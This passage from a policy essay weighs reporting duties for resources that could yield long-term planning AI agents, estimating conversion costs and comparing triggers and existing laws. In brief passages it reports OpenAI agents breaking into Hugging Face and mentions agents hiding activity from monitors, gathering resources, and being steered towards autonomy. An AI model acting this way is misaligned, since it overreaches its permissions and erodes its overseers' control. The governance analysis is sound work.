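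### What each resource saves

Two systems from 2026 help show how useful the different resources are. The first is Composer 2, a coding agent from Cursor, which makes a code editor. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Cursor trained the model further on code and then used reinforcement learning (RL) on long software tasks.

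The other system is Faraday, an agent from the company Inherent that replicates figures from scientific papers. Falck, Sabri and colleagues made it by applying RL to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026).

Having chips saves their owner money and time, but the owner still has to do all the computation. Ten thousand of the chips described above would need more than a year to do all 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with five weeks if their owner also had Company A's base model. Chips matter more where rivals can't get them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips.

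Base-model weights save the most compute. Company A's weights replace 91% of the total, and later training also works better on a better base model. Cursor tested this by training copies of a smaller model on code with three different amounts of compute, then giving each copy the same RL run. Copies that predicted code better before RL earned more reward after it.

A regulator shouldn't assume that a base model's current abilities limit what its holder could build from it. Some researchers argue that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. If so, a regulator could estimate the limits of a future agent by sampling the base model many times. But Cursor found that RL raised Composer 2's best result from repeated attempts as well as its average, which suggests that it learned to solve problems its starting model rarely or never solved.

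The retraining of imitators that Cohen described to Kraus as plausible in 2024 is now routine, at least for coding.

Experts used to spend a long time writing RL environments, but AI has made some of them much cheaper to produce. Falck and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro find and blank out the results figures in 100 papers, which produced 310 tasks. Staff checked each task by hand. The team estimates that papers from three large machine learning conferences could supply 36,000 more tasks a year.

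Environments for long-term goals are harder to mass-produce. If the reward depends on the state of a business six months later, each attempt takes six months unless somebody can simulate the business. A fast, realistic simulator of months-long projects would therefore lower the further cost of producing an LTPA much more than another thousand one-hour coding tasks.

Training code is small, but it can determine whether a run works. In Faraday's training, an AI judge scored each attempt and estimated how much each of the agent's turns had contributed. When the developers removed those estimates late in training, the agent's performance collapsed after about 50 steps.

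If a run costs $2 million and succeeds one time in five, a company should expect to spend $10 million per success. With code that works four times in five, it should expect to spend $2.5 million. But once someone publishes the code or the method, the further cost of producing an agent falls for everybody, and a government would learn nothing new from individual holders' reports, so the duty should cover only unpublished code.

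Access to a stronger model can replace work that a company would otherwise do itself. Besides using Gemini to make tasks, Faraday's developers had Claude Opus 4.7 write the marking guidelines and GPT-5.5 apply them. Faraday also delegates much of its programming to GPT-5.5. In one test, the developers switched an earlier version of Faraday, which had trained only with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, to GPT-5.5. Its scores on unfamiliar tasks rose without retraining, so a better product from one company can quickly lower another company's further cost.

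Access to a model is still less useful than possession, because the provider can monitor how a customer uses the model and cut the customer off. Millions of people also have access to strong models, so a law should count access only for those who have most of the other resources needed to build a dangerous agent.

### Counting resources together

If regulators assessed each resource separately, they would miss dangerous combinations. Turning Company B's base model into a dangerous agent would take $84 million of rented computing, which is above a $50 million ceiling. But if Company B also owns ten thousand idle chips, it only has to pay for electricity and staff.

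Under one possible definition, again with invented figures, a company has a covered resource if its combined holdings would let it build a dangerously capable LTPA within six months and for less than $50 million in further spending. The calculation should assume the best methods the company knows or anyone has published. The next table applies this definition to five companies. The times assume 10,000 chips, except in the last row.

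| What the company holds | What it must still pay for | Time needed | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's base model | $21 million of rented chips | 5 weeks | Yes |
| Company B's base model | $84 million of rented chips | 20 weeks | No |
| Company B's base model and 10,000 chips | Electricity and staff | 20 weeks | Yes |
| 10,000 chips only | Electricity and staff | 55 weeks | No |
| 100,000 chips only | Electricity and staff | 5 to 6 weeks | Yes |

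Without the time limit, the definition would cover every medium-sized data centre, because its owner could build almost anything cheaply by waiting long enough. The table leaves out environments and code. A company that had to create those from scratch would need more time and money, and an agency could add a standard allowance for them.

### What conversions have cost

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, showed that turning a base model into a strong reasoner could be cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied RL to its V3 base model, rewarding correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. In September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of this further training at $294,000 in chip rental, about a twentieth of what it had spent training V3.

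R1 was still far from a dangerous LTPA. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the total in the example. R1's training problems were also self-contained, and the grader marked each answer as soon as the model gave it, so nothing in this training rewarded plans that would take weeks to produce results.

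Cursor's conversions were much larger relative to the base model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), a Cursor employee said only about a quarter of Composer 2's training came from Kimi K2.5. Cursor reports that 85% of the compute for the next version, Composer 2.5, went into its own further training and RL.

Cursor's share of Composer 2.5's compute would cost roughly $23 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, not counting staff and failed experiments. This estimate assumes that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 30 trillion tokens. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights for each token, so its training compute would be about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was 15% of Composer 2.5's compute, Cursor's 85% was about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. RL often uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training, so the actual cost may have been higher.

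Composer 2 is closer than R1 to meeting the definition of an LTPA. When a task is too long for its context window, the model summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The reward at the end of the task applies to everything the model wrote along the way, including the summaries, so training favours early summaries that are useful much later. But the goal is still to finish a piece of software for a user. On the estimate above, Composer 2.5's total compute is about 12% of the total in the example, and much of it went into coding alone.

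Faraday shows how far a small amount of RL can improve a model at one kind of work. Before RL, Qwen3.6-27B did worse at replicating papers than any other agent that Falck and colleagues tested, even with help from GPT-5.5. After RL, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks it had trained on and on 60% of tasks from papers in other sciences. Giving GPT-5.5 better prompts didn't close the gap.

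The training took 659 steps, each with eight attempts at each of ten tasks, so Faraday made about 53,000 attempts. Each attempt could use a seventh of an Nvidia H200 chip to run experiments, for half an hour early in training and an hour later on. The experiments therefore used at most 5,300 chip-hours, which would cost about $16,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The AI judge also ran about 80,000 times. At an assumed $1 per run, judging would have cost about $80,000, five times as much as the experiments. These figures exclude the cost of running and training Faraday itself and of its calls to other models.

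Each attempt could contain at most 128,000 tokens. Even if every attempt had reached that limit, Faraday would have needed only about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate the text and train on it, less than 1/200,000 of the total in the example. A threshold around 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover a run this small unless it also counted the base model's compute.

Faraday itself is no threat to human control. It trained on tasks of an hour or less, and it would lose much of its skill if OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5. But in a trial with eight larger replications, which allowed up to eight hours and eight powerful chips, it outscored Claude on five. So training on short tasks can produce some ability on longer ones, and a regulator can't assume that an agent can only handle tasks as short as those it trained on.

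The largest change came from Moonshot's own further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of the open-weight model Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute, including RL across hundreds of fields. Constantin reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October. Anyone who downloaded K3 in July already had the starting point for a model far better at exploiting software flaws, although few of them would have had the money or skill to train it.

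K3.1 Pro is also the most general of these systems. In one internal test, it worked on software that makes a simulated human body walk, continuing through 167 "missions" and 420 reviews until the body could walk for 11.2 seconds instead of collapsing. The model sustained its pursuit of a single goal, but the test isn't evidence that it could do so while people tried to stop it, which is the ability that separates a dangerous agent from a merely persistent one.

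### How the last step gets cheaper for everyone

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why abilities spread even when nobody shares a model. They write a model's performance as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where i is the money a developer invests in compute, fₕ converts money into a number of operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve fₕ, and better algorithms improve fₐ. Either improvement has an access effect, which is that a given performance costs less, so more people can afford it. It also has a performance effect, which is that the same investment buys more performance than before.

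If an ability costs $500 million to produce this year and its cost falls by two-thirds each year, a company with a $1 billion budget can have it immediately, a company with $50 million can have it in three years, and a group with $5 million can have it in five. But after three years the largest company's $1 billion buys what would have cost $27 billion at the start, so by then it probably has abilities that nobody else can afford.

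Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first. This supports a reporting duty that starts with a few rich companies, since their reports would give governments the earliest warning. Governments could then prepare before other developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that the leading developers could use their better models to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

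Staying ahead helps less if the danger has a threshold. A group that reaches the threshold five years after the leader may do as much harm as the leader could have done, unless defences have improved. Pilz and colleagues also warn that some models might become inherently uncontrollable, and they advise governments to respond early to such capabilities.

Both effects apply to the further cost as well as the full cost. A list of covered resources would therefore grow every year even if nobody trained another base model, and it would come to include resources whose holders have less money and less experience of safety work.

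### When anyone can download the resource

Publishing a model's weights removes most of this delay. If Company A published its base model, a company with $21 million could build the dangerous agent straight away. Without that model, building the agent would cost about $231 million, and even if that cost fell by two-thirds a year, the company couldn't afford it for more than two years.

Open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that they were 6 to 12 months behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of many benchmarks, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three months. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on the day it came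 out, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. No open-weight model had previously come so close to the top. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that the weights were available by 5 November.

These figures are averages over benchmarks, and two models with the same scores may not be equally suited to long-term planning. But if the four-month lag also holds for base models, a government that learns of a closed base model one step from a dangerous agent has about four months before anyone can download an equivalent, and an annual report could easily arrive after that.

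An open release also makes the definition of a covered resource too broad. If a free model's further cost is $21 million, everyone with an internet connection "holds" a resource under the $50 million ceiling, including people who will never have $21 million. Requiring a report from everyone who downloads the model would be almost as bad. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that people download OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. A government couldn't learn who plans to train the model from millions of reports that somebody has the same file.

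Downloading a very large model is much easier than using it. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, storing the weights alone would take the memory of 22 H200 chips, and training the model takes considerably more memory. Millions of people could download a model like this, but only those with enough chips and money could convert it into a dangerous agent. Chips and money are less of a barrier for Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights would fit on one H200.

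The publisher is the natural party to report, and should do so before the release. Its report could replace those of all the downloaders, because the release lowers the remaining cost of building an LTPA for everyone at once. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, so the public announcement gave governments up to 12 days' notice. A useful report would add the training compute, an estimate of the cost of turning the model into an LTPA, and the results of small-scale attempts to do so.

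That estimate would partly concern how hard the publisher has made harmful training. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the hacking tasks, compared with 81% for the released model. Someone with the right data might recover the difference, and a report could include what it cost the publisher to recover it in a test.

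Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the most a developer can do is make undoing it onerous. They report that removing whole scientific fields from the training data seems to last better than teaching a model to refuse requests. This helps less against LTPAs, because the planning and coding skills that would make an agent dangerous are also the ones customers pay for.

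A reporting requirement for publishers may not reach those in other countries. Moonshot is in Beijing, and an American or European law might have little force there. Such a law could more easily reach the companies that train its models further. When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, its announcement did not say that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Users had to ask which model Cursor had started from. A government would have learned from a confidential report which base model Cursor had used, how much training it had added, and how long the training tasks were.

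The same case shows that several companies may hold parts of one project. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot, which made the base model Kimi K2.5, said that Cursor used it through Fireworks AI, which hosted the model and provided a platform for RL. Cursor had the environments, the code and the plan, so only Cursor could have described the whole conversion, though Fireworks could have confirmed how much computing the conversion used. A law should require the company directing the training to report, and should count what its suppliers provide as part of its resources.

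A duty on converters would still miss people who ignore it, and a government would struggle to detect a run the size of Faraday's. No one can recall weights once other people have copied them. Cohen told Kraus in 2024 that a model should not be open source if releasing it carried a substantial risk of critical harm. A government that agreed would need the power to delay a release, which a reporting duty alone does not provide.

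## Triggers other than training compute

A compute threshold would miss a training run as small as Faraday's unless it included the compute used to train the base model. Training compute also doesn't show whether a model makes long-term plans. A legislature could choose a different trigger, meaning the measurable fact that determines whether a developer must report. The main candidates are how long an agent acts alone, how strongly it tends to act alone, how much its developer spends, and which dangerous abilities it has displayed.

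### How long an agent acts alone

Osogami would limit how many actions an agent takes in a row without human intervention. Searching the web, sending an email and running a program are each one action. Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. Agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, whatever the starting state of the world.

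The argument assumes that one more action doesn't change the risk much. Each sequence of actions z has an unknown danger score g(z), and z is acceptable if g(z) ≤ 0. If adding one action raises the score by at most 1, and every sequence of 1,000 actions scores −1 or lower, then every sequence of 1,001 actions scores 0 or lower and is acceptable.

Suppose agents that run online shops may take 1,000 actions on their own, and a month passes without serious trouble. The regulator then raises the limit to 1,001. At that rate, doubling the limit would take 83 years. Raising it by 10% after each such month would double it in eight months, but the regulator would have to assume that 100 extra actions never make the difference between safe operation and serious trouble. Osogami wants the rule to slow the growth of agents' autonomy, and offers it as a baseline for further research.

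Osogami's version resembles licensing. A developer would submit a list of the agent's possible actions, a limit on the length of action sequences, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. A regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. Under a reporting duty, the developer would only have to notify the government before letting an agent exceed the current limit. Either version could cover an agent that a training-compute trigger would miss because the agent's skill comes from searching through plans while it runs.

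The rule is weak because it requires evidence about *all* shorter sequences. An agent with ten possible actions has 1,000 possible sequences of three actions and 10 billion sequences of ten. Nobody can test every sequence of 1,000 actions, so the evidence has to come from sequences that agents have already taken. If a million runs all go well, we can be 95% confident that no more than about three in a million would go badly. But if customers then start a million runs a day, that rate still allows about three disasters a day. The calculation also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, but a good planner may find a sequence that no agent has tried.

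Short sequences of actions can also be dangerous. Osogami assumes that no single action can cause a catastrophe from a normal state, and would prohibit agents with access to actions that could, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Running a program is harder to classify, because an agent could write a script that runs for a month and start it with one action. Osogami considers an agent unfit for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe. Applied strictly, this standard would exclude most coding agents. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled almost one million agent actions, and nearly half were in software engineering.

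Several agents can also divide a long sequence of actions among themselves. If three agents each take 400 actions on a shared project, none reaches 1,000, but together they take 1,200. Osogami would count connected actions together. A program that coordinates the agents could keep this count, and agents without a coordinator could report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to work separately, so a separate count for each agent would have missed their combined actions.

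Even one agent's actions can be hard to count. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but it can't reliably link separate requests from customers who have built their own agents. Measuring time instead of actions can mislead, because a more capable model may finish the same work sooner. Half of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes.

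The number of actions an agent takes also does not measure its planning horizon. A program that rebalances a pension fund once a year for 40 years takes only 40 actions.

### Measured agency

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring the agency of agents built on large language models (LLMs) separately from their intelligence. It divides agency into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently an agent keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people for help, and goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues a goal when its first approaches fail.

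They would read each dimension from the model's internal activity. For persistence, researchers would record that activity in situations where the model persists and in situations where it gives up. They would then train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activity that tells the two apart. The probe's weights also define a direction, v. Adding a multiple of v to the activity h at a chosen layer of the network,

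h → h + αv,

should make the model more persistent if α is positive and less persistent if it is negative. Boddy and Joseph call this control an "agency slider". An automatic controller would adjust α until a second probe showed the desired level. Regulators could then require agency tests before release, set limits for particular industries, and put a ceiling on the agency of any system. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher agency.

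The paper contains no experiments, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their approach still needs testing. An experiment with a similar approach gave mixed results. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained probes for five traits of an open-weight Qwen model and ran it as an agent 1,800 times. Steering the model towards autonomy worked, reducing its requests for the user's help from an average of 1.04 to 0.12 per task and increasing its other actions from 0.30 to 2.10.

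But all five directions mainly changed whether the model acted or deferred to the user. A regulator who set separate limits for rigidity, independence and persistence might therefore be measuring one trait three times. Persistence, the dimension closest to long-term planning, had the least accurate probe, and steering towards it didn't significantly change what the model did. Each run lasted at most five turns, so the experiment couldn't have shown persistence over weeks.

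An accurate probe can also mislead. Yap's probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools were almost equally accurate. Steering with the tool-use probe made the model use more tools, but steering with the risk probe only suppressed the model's activity. The risk probe apparently detected something that accompanies risk-taking without causing it.

If the method became reliable, it could detect a model that pursues goals more persistently than its developer intended, which training compute can't reveal. It would still be a poor trigger for open-weight models. Yap made a model more autonomous without retraining it, so anyone who downloads a model with low measured agency might be able to do the same. The method also requires a finished model, whereas the 2024 proposal calls for a decision before the agent exists.

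### What a developer spends

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

A spending trigger applies regardless of how a company makes its models more capable. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, could outperform many larger models at coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a California bill of that year. Under a spending trigger, a billion-dollar developer would still have to report on such a model. It would also have to report on dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a poorly guarded algorithm. This is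 useful for long-term planning agents (LTPAs) because an unpublished training method can itself be a covered resource.

The law also wouldn't need to define when a modified model becomes a new one, because a company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in the models it was training, storing or using.

A company might try to evade the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They are more concerned that dangerous abilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer to this.

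That is a serious gap for the 2024 proposal. In the earlier example, turning Company A's base model into a dangerous agent cost $21 million, about a fiftieth of the billion-dollar threshold. A spending trigger would cover the companies likely to reach dangerous capabilities first, but might miss whoever follows them a few months later with an open-weight model.

### Demonstrated capabilities

A law could require a report whenever a model displays an ability on an official list, regardless of the model's or developer's size. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation should define frontier models by their capabilities and regularly update the definition, partly because compute thresholds can miss distilled models. For LTPAs, the list might include pursuing a goal through months of work, hiding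 activity from monitors, and operating on computers that the developer doesn't control.

The level that requires a report should be well below the level that requires a halt, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a plan for a government-run AI project. Otherwise the government would learn of a danger only when it was already unacceptable.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, applied a similar idea to automated AI research in 2026. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop risk thresholds in advance, and commitments about what a company will do if its models reach them. If a model crossed a threshold, the government and companies would consider moving staff and computing power from automated research to safety work, society's defences or wider use of existing AI.

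IFP's possible thresholds include models improving faster than a set rate, an AI system discovering an efficient attack on a major encryption system, and misaligned behaviour that causes a set amount of harm. IFP stresses that these are only illustrations.

A model that automates research can make a long-term planning agent cheaper to build, even if it isn't one itself, and a training compute threshold wouldn't reflect the lower cost.

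The speed-up is hard to measure, however. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

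Under a law with a threshold of exactly 2, Anthropic could have argued that it didn't have to report. The law would work better if a company had to report as soon as it could no longer rule out a factor of 2. Cohen reasons about compute in the same way.

Employee surveys are an unreliable way to measure the speed-up. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, wording and level of detail, and its own research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. IFP suggests recording more concrete facts, such as how often people review AI's work and how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed.

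Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more basic objection to capability triggers, which is that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under the law. Hastings-Woodhouse would reduce this problem by also requiring reports at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever effective compute grows by a set factor. Under their safety frameworks, OpenAI already schedules tests for each doubling of effective compute, Anthropic for each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for each sixfold increase.

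Mandatory tests make it harder for a company to avoid checking what its model can do, but they can't detect every hidden ability. They also come too late to prevent the training run that produced the model.

### One small firm under each trigger

The start-up in the earlier example downloaded a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It spends $25 million a year, including $10 million on reinforcement learning (RL), enough to rent about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 2024 prices. The finished agent runs online shops for months and takes about 5,000 actions between human reviews.

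| Trigger | Must the start-up report? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP, including the base model | Yes | Before RL |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the base model | No | Never |
| More than 1,000 actions without human review | Yes | Before deployment |
| High measured agency | Perhaps, if probes become reliable | After RL |
| More than $1 billion in annual research spending | No | Never |
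| A listed dangerous ability | Only if a test finds one | After RL |

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would cover the start-up early enough, but it would also cover a firm that trained the same model to translate novels. The action limit would exclude a translator that stops after each page, but it would cover a simple program that checks the weather every minute, because that program would pass 1,000 actions in under 17 hours.

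An LTPA is worrying when it combines strong capabilities with a distant goal, so the main trigger should require evidence of both. A developer would report before training if the total compute, including the base model's, exceeded a fairly low threshold and the developer intended the system to pursue goals over a long period. The second condition should cover the period over which the developer rewards results, as well as the number of actions, so that it includes planners that act rarely. The start-up would then have to report before RL, while the translation firm and the weather program would be exempt.

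This combination would still miss a dangerous agent that took little compute to train, or one whose developer never intended it to plan far ahead. A trigger based on demonstrated capabilities, with compulsory tests, could catch some of those agents, but only after training. A trigger based on spending would also require the largest developers to report regularly, including on powerful base models they don't currently plan to turn into agents.

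*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also advises against relying on training compute alone, though it describes compute as perhaps the most attractive cost-based measure. Measurements of agency are too unproven to use in deciding who must report, but inspectors could try them on models that developers have already reported for other reasons.

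## What would be reported, and what laws already require

A trigger determines who must report. Whether the report is useful depends on what it contains, when it arrives and what the official who reads it can do next.

### What reports are for

The main benefit of reporting these resources is that it gives the government time to respond before a dangerous agent exists. Company A in the earlier example has a base model that it could turn into a dangerously capable long-term planning agent (LTPA) in five weeks, using 10,000 chips. If it reports the base model at once and starts the last stage three months later, the government has about four months. It would have no time if the duty covered only finished agents.

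Reports also help a regulator choose which companies to inspect. Suppose 200 companies have enough chips to matter, and five of them are training agents to pursue goals for months. A regulator that inspects ten companies a year at random has a 5% chance of inspecting any particular one of the five. If all five report honestly, the regulator can inspect all of them and use the other five inspections on companies whose reports seem doubtful.

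Reports would make a ban easier to enforce. A prosecutor may struggle to prove that a company meant to build a long-term planning agent. It is easier to prove that the company reported a translation system and then rewarded its model for six months of simulated profit, because the report and the training code are both in writing.

Kolt and colleagues describe benefits of reporting that don't depend on a ban. Developers could learn from each other's accidents, and companies that expected outsiders to examine their safety tests would have a reason to take more care. Scrutiny probably works better when the report is public, because a confidential report on a base model can embarrass a company only in front of its regulator.

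### When the recipient cannot act

One objection is that reports are useless to an office with no power to stop anything. OpenAI's experience in the Hugging Face case lends some support to this. Its staff overlooked an early warning and let the tests resume, though they had the power to keep them switched off. A government office would start with less information and would usually need legal authority to stop the tests.

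Without that authority, an office can still reduce some dangers. If a publisher reports that its next open-weight model is good at exploiting software flaws, the government can warn hospitals and power companies to fix flaws in their own software before the release. Reports also help legislators, who can otherwise be caught off guard. As an example, Kolt and colleagues cite early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models at all.

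The objection is right about the case that most worries Cohen and his co-authors. Suppose Company A reports that in six weeks it will start training its base model into a dangerous LTPA. If no law forbids this and no official can order a delay, the government can't use the six weeks' notice to stop it. The report could even do harm, because the company could later say in its defense that it had told the government. A reporting duty for LTPAs therefore needs to be paired with a ban, or at least with an emergency power to suspend training.

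### A useful report, field by field

Kolt and colleagues sort reportable information by who should see it. Only governments would learn about current and planned training runs, including the compute, the data and the training objectives, such as reward functions. Governments, other developers and outside experts would all receive safety test results, accounts of accidents and near misses, and evidence of dangerous abilities, including signs that a system can plan over the long term or seeks power.

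That scheme covers advanced models in general, and much of it concerns systems that a developer has already built and tested. A report on a covered resource has to focus on what its holder could build next. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some companies from testing rigorously. A duty to report resources is less likely to have this problem, because a company can't train a model without knowing what the training rewards or how many chips it has rented.

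The next table shows such a report, with invented entries, for the start-up that wants to build an agent to run online shops.

| Field | Why a regulator needs it | The start-up's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | To know who controls the project and who supplies parts of it | The start-up, its owners and a named engineer; a cloud company provides the chips |
| Resource | To know what the holder already has | Downloaded weights of a language model; an unpublished simulator that runs six months of an online shop in an hour; training code |
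| Compute | To estimate capability and further cost | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the base model, according to its publisher; another 1.4 × 10²⁵ planned, for about $10 million |
| Training method | To judge whether the model will learn to plan far ahead | Reinforcement learning (RL); the reward is the simulated shop's profit after six months |
| Planned use | To know what the agent will be able to affect | Running customers' shops, with up to 5,000 actions between human reviews; it can send email, set prices and place orders |
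| Security | To judge how easily someone could steal the model, or the model could get out | Weights in one rented data centre; six employees can copy them; no internet connection during training |
| Transfers | To know who else may soon hold the resource | Customers will use the agent through a website; no plan to publish the weights |
| Dates | To know how long the government has | Report filed on 15 January; training starts on 1 March and takes about six weeks on 4,000 chips |

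If the form collected only compute figures, the start-up would look unremarkable, since its total of 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about half of 10²⁶. The training method is far more informative, because a reward that arrives six simulated months after the first decision is strong evidence that the company is building an LTPA. The simulator makes such training affordable.

An official who read the report would know to ask what the simulated shop lets the agent do. If the agent can borrow money, hire people or rent computers, it may learn that gathering resources early raises its profit later. An agent that can only change prices and order stock is less worrying. The official could find out which actions are allowed by spending an afternoon with the simulator.

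The compute entry should explain how the company reached its figures, because a start-up that downloaded a model has to rely on the publisher's estimate. The holder entry should name suppliers because, as Cursor's case showed, one company may have the training plan while another has the chips.

### When the report is due, and who receives it

Kolt and colleagues leave the timing open. They suggest that a deadline could fall some number of days before or after deployment, or when a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk. Either deadline would usually come too late for a covered resource, because the company has finished training by then.

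A legislature can work out how much notice it needs. Let N be the days of notice before training starts, R the length of the training run, and D the days an agency needs to read the report, question the company and, if necessary, stop the run. The agency can act in time only if

N + R > D.

Suppose D is 45 days. On 10,000 chips, Company A's last stage takes 35 days, so the agency needs just over ten days' notice before training begins. On 100,000 chips, it takes 3.5 days, so the agency needs about six weeks' notice. A deadline of 72 hours after training begins would be nearly useless in the faster case, because the run takes only 83 hours. The law should therefore base the notice period on the fastest run a company could plausibly manage. It should also require a new report before the holder sells or publishes the resource, or changes what the training rewards.

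Kolt and colleagues think a government body that receives reports needs good information security, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. Independence matters because companies have priorities other than safety. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

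Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field. This suits incidents and test results better than LTPAs, which don't belong to either field. Someone has to see the base model, the simulator and the rented chips together to notice that they could produce a dangerous agent.

### Rules that governments have already made

The American rule closest to the 2024 proposal is no longer in force. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government about powerful models they were training or planning to train. They also had to report who held the models' weights, how they protected those weights, and what their safety tests had found. The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic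 sequences. The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to do 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

The order's definition also covered models that "could be easily modified" to perform well at dangerous tasks, including evading human control through deception. The word "easily" set a rough limit on the further cost of modification. Kolt and colleagues noted at the time that the order didn't say exactly what a report had to contain.

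In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to fill this gap. Companies would have told the department every quarter about large training runs and clusters, including those they planned for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer its questions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

Of these rules, the EU's AI Act is the strongest now in force for catching a model early. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their compute before they start training, so the two weeks can begin before the model exists. The Commission learns from the notification only that the model qualifies, but it can then demand technical documentation, which must describe the training method, the compute and what the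 model is designed to optimise for.

The Act is less suited to conversions that need little compute. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of its developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The start-up's RL comes to 35% of the base model's compute, so it would just qualify. If Company A published its base model, someone else could turn it into a dangerous LTPA with only 10% of the original compute, well below the threshold. The rule therefore exempts those who need the least additional compute, whereas a test based on further cost would target them.

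California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about each new model and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Those summaries are the law's best source of early warning, because a company may not have released its most capable models. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

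An emergency office is a sensible place to report a disaster, but it is less likely to employ anyone who can evaluate a reward function.

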